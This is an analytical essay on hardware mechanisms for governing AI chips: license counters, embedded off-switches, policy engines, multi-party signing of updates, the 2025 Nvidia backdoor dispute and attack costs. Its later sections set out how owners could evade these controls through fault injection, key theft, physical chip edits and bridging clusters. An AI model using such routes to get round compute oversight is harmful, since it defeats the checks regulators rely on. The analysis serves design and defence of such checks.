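AI development has already changed in ways that some fixed rules could not absorb. Petrie and Aarne consider a method in which the developer declares the whole computation before it starts, and the chip checks the declaration and then confirms that the work matches it. This suits a "dense" model, which performs the same operations on every input. DeepSeek's V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that for each piece of text it selects parts of its network, containing 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Because the selection depends on the text, nobody can fully declare the operations in advance.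 A chip hardwired to require a complete declaration could not have accepted V3, whereas a policy engine could have switched to having the developer declare each operation as it happens.

Reasoning models may require another rule change. OpenAI's o1 and o3 improved partly by doing more computation while answering a question, which a limit on training operations would miss. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that it was unclear how important it would become to check work other than the main training run. With a policy engine, the issuer can wait until after the chip is built to decide whether to check such work.

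The distinction between unforeseen and complicated rules isn't perfect, because complicated rules are more likely to contain mistakes that nobody foresees. Even Rocket Chip's method of locking its memory-protection rows, a much simpler mechanism, contained an error. If engineers made a similar mistake when building rule C into fixed circuits, they could not correct it on chips already sold. Code therefore has some value even for a rule known in advance.

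New code also takes time to write. Petrie and Aarne estimate that basic automated checks, such as counting the operations behind a result, would take four person-years. More sophisticated checks, such as recognizing reinforcement learning, could take ten or more. At that rate, ten programmers would need at least a year to write the harder checks, while BIS issued the diffusion rule and announced its withdrawal within four months.

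### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips with a rule that depended on recognizing a particular workload. In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum, then the main currency mined on graphics cards, at about half speed. The card's software slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, while games ran at full speed.

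In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally lifted its limit on Ethereum mining speed in a test version of its driver. In May it introduced a revised RTX 3060 and extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate". These changes did not apply to cards it had already sold. By May 2022 miners had software that could mine Ethereum on the limited cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and in October technology news sites reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer applied the limit.

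Programmability let Nvidia introduce the limit five months after launching the first cards in the series and remove it with a driver update once the rule had no purpose. But software also let Nvidia switch the limit off by accident, and extending the rule to the other models required newly made cards.

Ethereum mining should have been unusually easy to recognize, because every miner had to perform the same published calculation or the network would reject the result. An AI developer, by contrast, can rearrange a training run in many ways and still get a useful model. But Nvidia designed the mining limit for a consumer product, so its failure is weak evidence about a check built to resist determined attackers.

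Anyone who writes a rule that depends on recognizing workloads also has to trade off false alarms against missed violations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs break a rule and that a classifier is right about 95% of the lawful jobs and 95% of the unlawful ones. Ansari reports this accuracy for recognizing AI training by cooperative users. The classifier would flag 9 or 10 unlawful jobs and about 50 lawful ones, and policy code that acted on every alarm would stop them all. If the alarms went to the issuer instead, its staff could ask questions before anyone lost access.

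Petrie and Aarne add that an owner who doesn't mind being caught could keep changing a forbidden workload until the classifier accepted it. An owner who wants to avoid detection would have to be more careful, especially if the chip keeps its logs. The issuer could later improve the classifier and run it on those logs, which might reveal violations the earlier version missed.

### Applying the rule before renewal

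If the issuer applies the rule, the chip doesn't have to understand it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an issuer could renew licenses only after auditors had received evidence that the chip's use met the agreed rule. In a fuller version of this arrangement, the chip takes measurements and enforces the decision, but an outside server makes it:

1. The chip records its activity during the current license and signs a report.
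2. The owner sends the report to the server with any other information the rule requires, such as the user's identity.
3. The server applies the current rule to the report, the owner's information and the issuer's own records.
4. If the request passes, the issuer signs a new license. Otherwise, the chip stops when its allowance runs out.

When the rule changes, the issuer rewrites the software on the server, and the chip keeps the same counter, signature check and enforcement point. The server can also use facts that no chip can measure. To apply the diffusion rule, for example, it would keep a running total of the licensed chips in each country.

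The issuer can act without a written rule. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licenses for many owners if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system.

The server could also control connections between chips. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming a cluster, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of other chips. The authority can add limits on time or bandwidth. It could therefore tighten rule B from 255 partners to 100, or make an exception for a weather service, without changing the code on any chip.

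The server can still have incorrect information about what the chips are doing. If they report only clock cycles, the reports show how long each chip ran, but the server has to rely on the owner's account of what it was used for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center to answer users' questions when the whole site is training one model. A developer could also describe the stages of one large training run as several unrelated runs. More detailed reports would make such claims easier to check, but would reveal more about the developer's work.

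### Privacy, delay, offline use and trust

How much privacy the developer loses depends on how much detail the server needs. At Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 10 kilobytes of operation descriptions a second, one chip would produce 5 gigabytes during a rule A license. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 500 terabytes, and these records could reveal how the developer trains its models. A report that contained only the chip's ID, its operation count and a few totals could fit in a few hundred bytes. It would reveal much less, but it could support only rules based on those totals.

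Petrie and Aarne mention two ways to protect detailed logs. The owner could keep them on site unless an incident required an investigation, as with an airplane's flight recorder, or regulators could receive them after a set delay. Neither works well with frequent renewals, because the issuer can't base a decision on a log it hasn't received. A policy engine has its clearest advantage in this case, because it can examine the details inside the enclosure and release only the answer.

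A server that checks only at renewal also reacts slowly. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 2 × 10^25 operations during one rule A license. They would pass the EU's threshold after 2.9 days and could continue for another 2.9 days before the next renewal. To keep the excess below 10^24 operations, the issuer would need to limit each license to about seven hours. A policy engine could stop the run within seconds. This delay matters for a strict limit like rule C, but much less for the EU's rule, which requires the developer to notify the Commission but not to stop the run.

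More frequent checks would interrupt lawful work. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. If every restart had needed the server's approval and each approval had taken ten minutes, the cluster would have lost about 78 hours, or 6% of the 54 days. The server could avoid most of this delay by approving the whole run once and allowing restarts, though it would then have to accept restarted jobs without confirming that they belonged to the same run.

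Isolated data centers can load licenses by hand, but an outside check also requires reports from the chips. A one-way connection could bring licenses in but could not send these reports out to the server. The owner would have to inspect them for secrets and copy them onto a drive, which is feasible for a few totals per chip but not for 500 terabytes of logs. A policy engine can check the work without outside contact, unless the rule depends on new information from outside.

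The owner also has to trust the issuer to apply the published rule, because the owner can't see what happens on the issuer's server. An issuer might refuse a renewal for political reasons, favor one company over another, or change the rule without notice. Petrie thinks that chip manufacturers should probably not make these decisions, because they might approve a request to avoid bad publicity. By contrast, anyone can inspect policy code if the issuer publishes it, and the chip can prove which version it is running.

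Within one country, a company can appeal to a court if the issuer treats it unfairly, but rival states have no comparable authority above them. Petrie and Aarne doubt that rival states would all trust any single organization with such a detailed view of their AI programs. Checks that run on an outside server therefore seem well suited to domestic regulation and export licensing, where a government already decides who may have the chips. For a treaty between rivals, the states would probably have to run the server jointly or limit it to totals they were willing to share.

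## Who can change the rules and how changes reach the chip

Rival states that agreed to run such a server together would still have to decide who holds the signing keys. The chip's design determines what the key holders can do.

A license issuer can stop a chip by declining to renew its license. Petrie and colleagues call this a discretionary mechanism, because the issuer can refuse one owner and approve another, even for reasons the chip can't measure. But a plain license counter gives the issuer no way to change the rule or read the owner's data.

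Whoever signs rule tables can also change the limits, within the ranges built into the circuit. In the earlier example, the signer could shorten a license from 58 days to 8 minutes but not to zero. The signer could also isolate one chip by leaving its ID off the group's list.

Whoever signs policy code can change anything the engine can reach. If the engine reads the accelerator's memory and can send messages, new code could copy a model's weights to an outsider. Dalrymple wants to rule this out by letting the authority decide only which computations may run, so that the owner could trust that no future update would expose or alter data.

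A one-way connection would physically prevent new code from sending anything. But the signers could still write a policy that stops the chip until the owner hands over a report by other means.

Policy code normally applies to everyone, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to single out one owner. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that a group of states could slow a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one rival.

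### Approval by several parties

To keep any one party from changing the rules alone, a chip can require signatures from k of n authorized parties. Suppose five states hold keys and the chip requires four signatures. Petrie and Aarne's sample code would handle an update as follows:

1. The chip computes a hash of the update.
2. It takes the first attached signature and looks for the signer on its stored list of five states. If the signer isn't there, it ignores the signature.
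3. It also ignores any signer it has already counted, so one state can't sign four times.
4. It verifies the signature against the hash, using the public key stored for that state. If the signature is valid, the chip adds one to its count.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other signatures and accepts the update when the count reaches four. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

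Any two of the five states can block an update by refusing to sign. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but that would be one refusal here, and the other four states could still approve the update.

The preferred arrangement in one proposal requires every approver to sign a rule change, and it assumes the approvers are a small group of major states or blocs. Requiring unanimity makes it hard to pass a rule that serves only one side's interests, but it also slows agreement and lets the state most willing to accept risk veto any new safety rule. Smaller states might share one vote as a bloc.

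With a lower quorum, a majority could use the rules to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

A quorum works differently for licenses, because a chip stops without a signed license. In his 2024 firmware design, Petrie suggested that two-thirds of approved regulators might have to sign each license. With six regulators, that means four signatures, so any three could stop every chip by not signing. Petrie and colleagues also consider accepting a license from any one of several governments. With six governments, all six would have to refuse before a chip stopped, but a single careless or corrupt issuer could keep it running.

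Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different quorums for different kinds of update. With nine signers, for example, the chip might require seven signatures for new code but only five for a new parameter within a set range.

The chip would have to compare the new package with the old one to determine the type of update. If it relied on a label in the package, five signers could label new code as a parameter change. Changing the allowed parameter range should also take seven signatures. Even then, five signers could cut license duration from 58 days to 8 minutes if the range allowed it, so both ends of the range need to be tolerable.

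### Updates that change who can approve updates

An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required, which Dalrymple calls having "a quorum to change the quorum". He wants this so that one government, or a few, could start the system and others could join later without anyone making new chips.

The power to change the signing rules needs its own limit. Suppose a chip accepts any update signed by three of five states. Three of them could sign an update that removes the other two from the list of signers. The excluded states couldn't reverse the change, because the chip would no longer count their signatures. The remaining three could then approve an update that lowers the requirement to one signature. After that, any one of them could update the chip alone, even though every step had followed the chip's rules.

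The designers could require all five signatures for any change to the list or the quorum. They would have to put that requirement in logic that ordinary updates can't replace, or three states could remove it first. One state that lost its key or refused to cooperate could then prevent any change to the list. Requiring four signatures would avoid this, but four states could then expel the fifth.

Fixed logic also can't easily prevent delegation. Three states could approve policy code that follows any instructions signed by one of them. That state could then change the rule in practice, even though the official list would still have five names. The signers would have to notice this in the code and refuse to approve it.

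Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently. Petrie and colleagues add that even if this became feasible, the people who can set the rules might not choose to limit themselves.

Aarne and Petrie consider a simpler limit, under which rules can only become more permissive. The issuers could do this by never forcing an update, since owners would install only updates that gave them more freedom. For example, after a serious AI accident, states might ban all workloads above a moderate number of operations and then gradually allow specific kinds. Owners would not need to fear stricter rules later, but the issuers could not add a restriction if they discovered a new danger.

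### Using licenses to force an update

Owners can choose when to update a policy engine that only produces evidence, because each signed certificate shows which rules the chip was following. But if the engine is supposed to enforce a new rule, an owner can avoid that rule by not installing the update.

Petrie and Aarne's remedy is to put a minimum software version in each license. Suppose a chip runs version 7 and the issuers approve version 8. Every new license then requires at least version 8. The chip will not operate under a new license until it runs version 8, so the owner has to update it before the old licenses run out.

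The delay depends on how many old licenses the owner has and how long each lasts. Suppose each license lasts 90 days. When version 8 comes out, the owner has just started one license and holds another in reserve. Both accept version 7, so the owner can ignore the new rule for up to 180 days by using them one after the other. If each license lasts L days and the owner holds r unused ones, the longest delay is (r + 1) × L days.

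A delay of 180 days is long for a rule about training, because a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete six 29-day runs of 10^26 operations each in that time. If the new version came out at a random point during the current license, the average delay would be 135 days.

These figures are for a chip that measures time with a secure clock. If the chip counts cycles instead, an owner could leave it idle and save the allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest that regular usage reports might reduce this risk.

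Shorter licenses reduce the delay, but they require more renewals and leave the owner less protected if the issuer's service fails. The table applies to an owner who holds one license in reserve and normally replaces it as soon as it comes into use.

| Length of each license | Renewals per chip per year | Longest delay before an update | Longest outage the chip is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
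| 90 days | 4 | 180 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 12 | 60 days | 30 days |
| 7 days | 52 | 14 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last row matches the speed at which Dalrymple would like to update policies in an emergency. He suggests broadcasting signed rules, which isolated data centers could receive through a one-way connection. Petrie and Aarne propose the same kind of connection for frequent license renewals. A one-way connection would not work for Petrie's embedded off-switch, because its blocks must send out a new nonce before each renewal.

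The license reserve that protects an owner from an outage also lets the owner postpone a new rule. The issuer can't prevent this delay without also removing that protection, unless the chip can keep doing something useful after its license expires.

### Deadlines built into the software

Aarne and Petrie propose a deadline built into each update. A version would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock if the owner hadn't installed a newer one. Early versions might last only a month so that the issuers could fix bugs quickly. Unlike a license's expiry date, this deadline would be the same for every owner.

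It also creates a crisis if the approvers can't agree on the next version. All the chips would stop, and a state could demand concessions in return for its signature. In the worst case, a state that had secretly found a way around the check on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign, and keep using its own.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for some of its data centers, and the chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

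Requiring more signatures would make secret extensions harder but bring back the risk of deadlock. With three approvers and two signatures required, any two could still refuse and make demands of the third. States could also require proof from the chips of which version they were running, although an owner might claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie's most technical remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not approve two versions for the same period. They leave the details to future research.

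### When lawful work stops

Owners can lose the use of their chips without breaking any rule, most simply when the license issuer has an outage. The usual remedies are longer licenses, a reserve, and a backup way to deliver renewals. Petrie (2024) suggests that regulators approve licenses and manufacturers distribute them from their existing servers. Regulators would then not have to run a large online service, but a failure at either organization could interrupt renewals.

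Lost keys are more serious because the damage may be permanent. Besides keeping the backups that Petrie recommends, issuers can require a quorum of signatures. If a chip needs three of five, the signers can still update it after two of them lose their keys. If a third key is lost, nobody can approve another update, including one that would replace the missing keys. The signers should replace a lost key while at least three remain.

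A faulty update might reject ordinary workloads or close links that should stay open. Rollback protection makes the fault harder to fix, because the owner can't reinstall the previous version. The issuers would have to sign the old code again under a higher version number. They could reduce the damage by sending each update to a small group of chips first and raising the minimum version for the rest later.

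An issuer might also refuse a renewal for political reasons, and government policy can change within months. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and by July had promised to allow them again.

That restriction affected only new sales. If the H20 had needed an operating license, the government could have applied the same policy to chips already in China. An owner with a 90-day license and another in reserve could probably have waited out the restriction, but an owner with weekly licenses could not have.

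Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments should be able to prove which licenses they have issued or withheld. Such proof could expose unfair treatment, but it would not restart a chip. A more direct protection is to avoid forced updates and licenses. Owners could commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, and other parties could verify that the owners could not cancel early. States that wanted to continue would renew their commitments before the old ones expired, which would give the others some warning if one planned to leave.

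### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset is a set of permissions that remains in force when a license or software version expires. The chip would then lose some abilities but would not stop entirely. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights.

The baseline could allow any work on a small cluster that has only a slow connection to the outside. Rule B's closed groups of 256 chips could be these clusters, since each group would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations.

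It could also allow specific programs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular AI model with certain safeguards. Many chips used only to answer users' questions could then run without a license, and owners would apply for one mainly to develop new models. But Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may emerge long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the approval. A state that could sign such approvals alone might also exempt its own work from an international agreement.

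In Petrie and Aarne's version, the baseline slows the accelerator without stopping it. They acknowledge that the right speed is hard to choose, because it must be slow enough to discourage owners from ignoring new rules but fast enough to give them meaningful protection.

The main objection is that an irrevocable baseline makes flaws hard to fix. Suppose an owner finds a way to make several groups of 256 chips work as one large cluster under the baseline. The issuers can write a correction, but the owner has no reason to install it and can stay on the flawed version by letting the license expire. Any method of forcing the correction onto the chip would also let the issuers remove the owner's guaranteed permissions, so the baseline would no longer be irrevocable.

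A small, simple baseline would be easier to get right, and fixed circuits for rule B are simpler than a general policy engine. Even a correct baseline may become too permissive if better algorithms make a small amount of computation more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie consider baselines very difficult for early flexHEG devices but think designers might add them later. They also doubt that major states would accept a baseline in place of a veto if the baseline kept them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

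### The 2025 dispute over backdoors

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. In the statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology. It did not name the experts or describe a test that had found such a feature.

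Nvidia denied the allegation and made its wider case in an August post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber argues that a hardwired kill switch creates a single point of failure, while good security uses several layers of protection. He points out that Nvidia's GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and he compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

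His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system.

Parts of this argument fit some designs better than others. The Clipper Chip threatened the privacy of data, which a plain license counter doesn't read, so it is more like a policy engine whose signers can change what the engine reveals. Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads enforcement over thousands of circuits, but all of them may still depend on one issuer's key. A quorum would reduce that dependence. The parking-brake comparison fits any operating license, even one the manufacturer openly discloses, because the owner still needs someone else's permission to use the product.

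CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill requires none of the things Nvidia fears. It quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It argues that software could estimate a chip's location without reading its data or affecting its work, and that the owner would control that software. However, PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) noted that the bill also called for an assessment of ways to stop unauthorized use.

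CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's statement that software features controlled by the user are not hardware backdoors. But Nvidia wrote "optional software features", and the group left out "optional", which matters because the law could require the software. The group's reply is fairly convincing about location checks, but it doesn't defend operating licenses, since the group says it opposes kill switches too.

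Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025. The company said its GPUs have no feature that would let Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia develops chip‑tracking tech to show where its AI processors really are* (2025). Nvidia also planned to publish the software's source code so that outside researchers could examine it.

Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for some customers, but what it can do still seems limited. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

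There is little evidence that manufacturers have used a kill switch to enforce export rules. Sharma wrote in *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 newspaper column, that there was no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to this. Such a feature could still exist, and a buyer would need to inspect the design to be more confident that it doesn't.

The Chinese regulator objected to chip tracking when US lawmakers had only proposed it. Chips that needed a license from the US government would probably meet stronger resistance, although some buyers might accept them if export rules otherwise barred the sale. Letting either government issue the license would protect Chinese owners from a US refusal, but the US could no longer stop those chips on its own.

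## How each design widens the attack surface

Holders of the signing keys can change what a chip does by signing the changes. An attacker must steal those keys or change the chip's behavior without them. The attack surface is every input, interface and stored value through which an attacker could do either. A more flexible design has a larger attack surface because a chip that accepts new rules must also read them, store them and reject forgeries.

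Attackers may also try to use the embedded off-switch's security blocks to stop lawful work, steal data or alter results, rather than to gain free use of the chip. Petrie wants the off-switch to withstand such attacks.

### Inputs, state, code and keys

| Design | Inputs an attacker can shape | State that must stay intact | Code or circuits that read untrusted data | Keys that must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
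| Firmware license counter | License files, firmware files, clock and power supply | Allowance, record of used licenses, minimum firmware version, chip ID | Boot code and license-checking firmware | Regulator's license key, manufacturer's firmware key, chip's identity key |
| Embedded off-switch | Signed nonces, clock and power supply | Allowance and current nonce in each block | No code; a signature circuit in each block | Issuer's license key |
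| Fixed evaluator | Licenses, rule tables, chip lists, messages from other chips, measured activity, clock and power supply | Cycle count, current table and its version | No code; circuits that read tables, signatures and chip IDs | License key, table key, each chip's identity key |
| Policy engine | All of the above, plus policy packages, workload data, instructions and operation logs | Policy code and its version, list of signers, logs, operation counts, clock | Boot code, package loader, any interpreter or runtime, and the policy itself | Policy signers' keys, license key, firmware key, identity key, keys for links |

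The two designs differ most in the inputs they read. A license counter reads a small file with a few fixed fields, and the chip can reject any file that doesn't match that format. A policy engine also reads the owner's workload, which the owner can design to trigger a flaw in the engine.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of flaw that such data could exploit. One is a firmware error, such as a buffer overflow, in which input too long for its reserved space overwrites adjacent data. The other is a policy error, in which the policy runs exactly as written but misclassifies a forbidden workload. An attacker can also add bridge devices that join supposedly separate clusters, without tampering with the chips.

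Every design depends on accurate measurements. For the firmware counter, Petrie suggests comparing several meters and discarding the rest of the current license if they disagree. Without such a penalty, an owner could keep trying until a false reading passed. He also suggests tying the license check to an operation the chip performs constantly, so no workload can avoid it.

Designers can remove some inputs. Ma, Forzani and their colleagues treat an AI model running on the chip as a possible attacker, so they give software no access to their throttling controls. The chip still has to get the order to slow down, and if that order comes from outside, the owner can block it and the chip keeps running at full speed. A chip that needs a license stops when its allowance runs out, so blocking a new license doesn't keep it running.

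### Copyable attacks and physical edits

Scale helps the defender more against some attacks than others because unlocking n chips costs F + n × c, where F is the cost of finding a method and c is the cost of applying it to one chip.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Finding a logic flaw costs $10 million, and exploiting it costs $20 per chip. Developing a physical edit costs $3 million, plus $30,000 of laboratory work per chip.

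| Attack | One chip | 10,000 chips | Average per chip for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic flaw | About $10 million | $10.2 million | $1,020 |
| Physical edit | About $3 million | $303 million | $30,300 |

The physical edit is cheaper than the logic flaw for up to 233 chips. At 10,000 chips, it costs about 30 times as much, because the attacker pays for the laboratory work on every chip.

A well-funded attacker could still afford physical edits. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. In the example, it could afford to edit about 33,000. To keep it below 10,000, the defender would have to raise the cost of each edit to about $100,000.

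Petrie would make edits riskier, and so more expensive, by placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a mistake damages the chip. If half the edits failed and each failure destroyed a $30,000 chip, 10,000 working chips would cost $903 million instead of $303 million. He adds that the smallest features on modern AI chips are too fine for most common editing tools to resolve.

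Ansari considers it economically implausible for anyone, even a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That seems right for work inside the silicon, but attackers can make simpler physical changes on an industrial scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centers. They also warn that the microscopes and ion beams used for work inside chips are becoming cheaper.

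Evasion is also harder to keep secret when it involves more people. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that evades domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, although Volkswagen's emissions cheating involved dozens. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure would be about 10% with ten people loading altered software and about 95% with 300 technicians editing chips.

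A thief who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one device that holds them. In that case, the difficulty of repeating an attack across many chips gives no protection, and the thief could choose the physical method because it is cheaper for a single chip. This matters most for policy engines that can read the accelerator's memory.

### Stolen signing keys

With a stolen license key, c is almost zero, because the thief can sign a license for another chip as easily as for the first. The chip can't detect the forgery because the signature is valid. The issuer might notice if a chip's signed usage report showed more work than it had licensed, but an owner who no longer cares about being caught would stop sending reports.

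Requiring a quorum of signatures raises F. If a chip requires four of five signatures and each key costs $20 million to steal, the attacker must spend $80 million. This assumes that stealing one key doesn't make the next easier to steal. If all five parties bought the same model of signing device, a flaw in it could make the later thefts much cheaper. Using a different key for each batch of chips has the same weakness if the issuer stores the keys together.

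The harm from a stolen key also depends on the design, because the thief gets whatever powers the key gave its owner. With a firmware counter, theft of the manufacturer's key is as dangerous as theft of the regulator's.

Keys inside the chips also need protection. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who copies a chip's identity key to a second chip in another location, then uses the second chip to answer location checks. Petrie's main off-switch has no identity key to copy, but it also can't prove which chip is requesting a license.

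### How size affects the chance of a flaw

More code gives programmers more chances to make a mistake. If each of L lines independently has a small chance d of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − d)^L, or about 1 − e^(−dL).

Nobody has measured d for these designs, so the table uses three assumed values. A small counter might take 2,000 lines, and a policy engine with its supporting software might take 100,000.

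| Assumed flaw density | Chance of a flaw in 2,000 lines | Chance of a flaw in 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| One per million lines | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| One per 100,000 lines | 2% | 63% |
| One per 20,000 lines | 9.5% | 99.3% |

The larger program is always more likely to have a flaw, but the exact odds are less certain than the model suggests. Flaws are probably not independent, because a programmer who misunderstands a file format may make the same mistake wherever the program reads that format. At one flaw per 20,000 lines, the larger program has five flaws on average. If flaws always came in groups of five and the average stayed the same, the chance of having at least one would fall from 99.3% to 63%.

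Bug density is probably not constant either. Code that reads untrusted files is more exposed than code that adds two trusted numbers, and careful review lowers the density in the parts it covers. But large programs have more ways for their parts to interact. Ten modules form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of error in either design, but proofs are easier for small designs.

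A small mechanism can still contain a serious mistake, as the row-locking error in Rocket Chip shows. Products built for security have also had flaws. Ansari cites Foreshadow and Plundervolt among repeated vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive programs inside a processor.

### The value of many copies

Designers can also put thousands of copies of a small circuit on a chip. The off-switch's blocks take up little of the chip, and an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the rest. A policy engine is too large to copy that often. Petrie and Aarne consider using three guarantee processors that vote, but most designs would probably have one for each accelerator or group of accelerators.

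Many copies help most against fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a circuit, for example with a voltage change or a laser pulse, so that it makes an error. A single well-timed error could make a failed signature check look like a success. On an unprotected device, this can defeat secure boot and let unauthorized firmware run.

A single processor can protect against disturbances by repeating important checks and comparing the results. Petrie proposes further defenses for his blocks, including random timing, so that one disturbance can't affect them all at the same step. Detector circuits could also reset a block's allowance when they sense a disturbance.

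If an attack has an independent chance p of defeating each of m blocks, its chance of defeating all of them is p^m. Even when p is 99%, the chance of defeating 1,000 blocks is about 0.004%.

But this figure applies only if the chip is useless until the attacker defeats every block. Suppose instead that the 1,000 blocks protect 100 computing units that can work separately, with ten blocks for each unit. The attacker then has about a 90% chance of freeing any given unit and would free about 90 of the 100. The blocks should therefore control paths that the whole chip needs, as well as individual units.

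If some route through the chip had no block on it, an owner could rewrite the workload to use only that route, without having to attack the blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path for calculation and data. A missed path would exist on every chip of that design, so the attack would be easy to copy.

The independence assumption also fails if all the blocks have the same flaw. Let q be the chance that the shared design has a flaw the attacker can exploit. The chance of defeating the whole chip is then q + (1 − q) × p^m. If q is 1%, this chance never falls below 1%, however many blocks the designers add.

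Using several block designs would reduce this risk. Petrie suggests using several signature algorithms and physical layouts, in addition to the variants that avoid random numbers or public-key cryptography. O'Gara and colleagues would also vary the design from chip to chip, partly by using reconfigurable circuits. If 10,000 chips were divided equally among four designs with no common flaw, a method that defeated one design would unlock only 2,500 chips. But the designers would have to get four designs right, and a flaw in any of them could stop lawful owners from using their chips.

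Ansari doubts that a block of about 40,000 transistors has room for realistic defenses. He points to smart cards, where protection against fault injection and leaks of secret data takes extra area and power. His objection is stronger for the variants that store secret keys, because they need both kinds of protection. A block in the main design has no secret to leak, but it still needs protection against fault injection.

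If the extra defenses made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would use 1.6 billion transistors, or 2% of those in an H100, so area alone may not be the obstacle. Fitting larger blocks into so many parts of a fast chip would be harder.

Copies also can't correct a backdoor in the original design. Ansari considers supply-chain tampering by states a more serious threat than state edits to individual chips, because one change during design or manufacturing can spread through an entire production run. The same threat applies to evaluators and policy engines.

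### Protecting a single policy engine

A policy engine with no duplicate needs stronger physical protection. Petrie and Aarne consider two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one erases keys or disables the chip when it detects an intrusion.

The enclosure might detect tampering with a mesh of fine conductors in its wall, since cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, unusual temperatures or changes in voltage. The device could respond by burning fuses, applying a damaging voltage, or igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip. The sensors need a battery because an attacker would otherwise start by disconnecting the power.

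Another option is to derive a secret key from small physical differences in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those differences and destroys the key, so no battery is needed. The key could decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs to run. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee, could use it on every chip. The enclosure would still make keys harder to extract, but it would no longer stop anyone from using the chips.

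Heat makes physical protection harder because an enclosure must let it out without giving tools a way in. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop could transfer heat at the enclosure wall. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and that nobody has tested the available protections extensively on AI chips.

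The enclosure's size also affects the cost of an attack. If it cost $1 million to open a rack of 72 GPUs without triggering the sensors, the attacker would pay about $13,900 per GPU. Separate enclosures might each be cheaper to open, but the attacker would have to open 72 of them.

Large enclosures are also hard to maintain. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run to confirmed hardware issues. The run used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and had 466 interruptions of all kinds, so hardware caused at most about 360 unexpected ones. If a tenth of those required a replacement part, a 72-GPU rack would need to be opened about once a year. Spare GPUs inside the enclosure could postpone this, but they would add to the cost.

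False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure held one accelerator and wrongly detected an intrusion once a century, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 1,000 false alarms a year. Erasing keys each time would be a nuisance, and destroying the accelerators would cost $30 million a year at $30,000 each.

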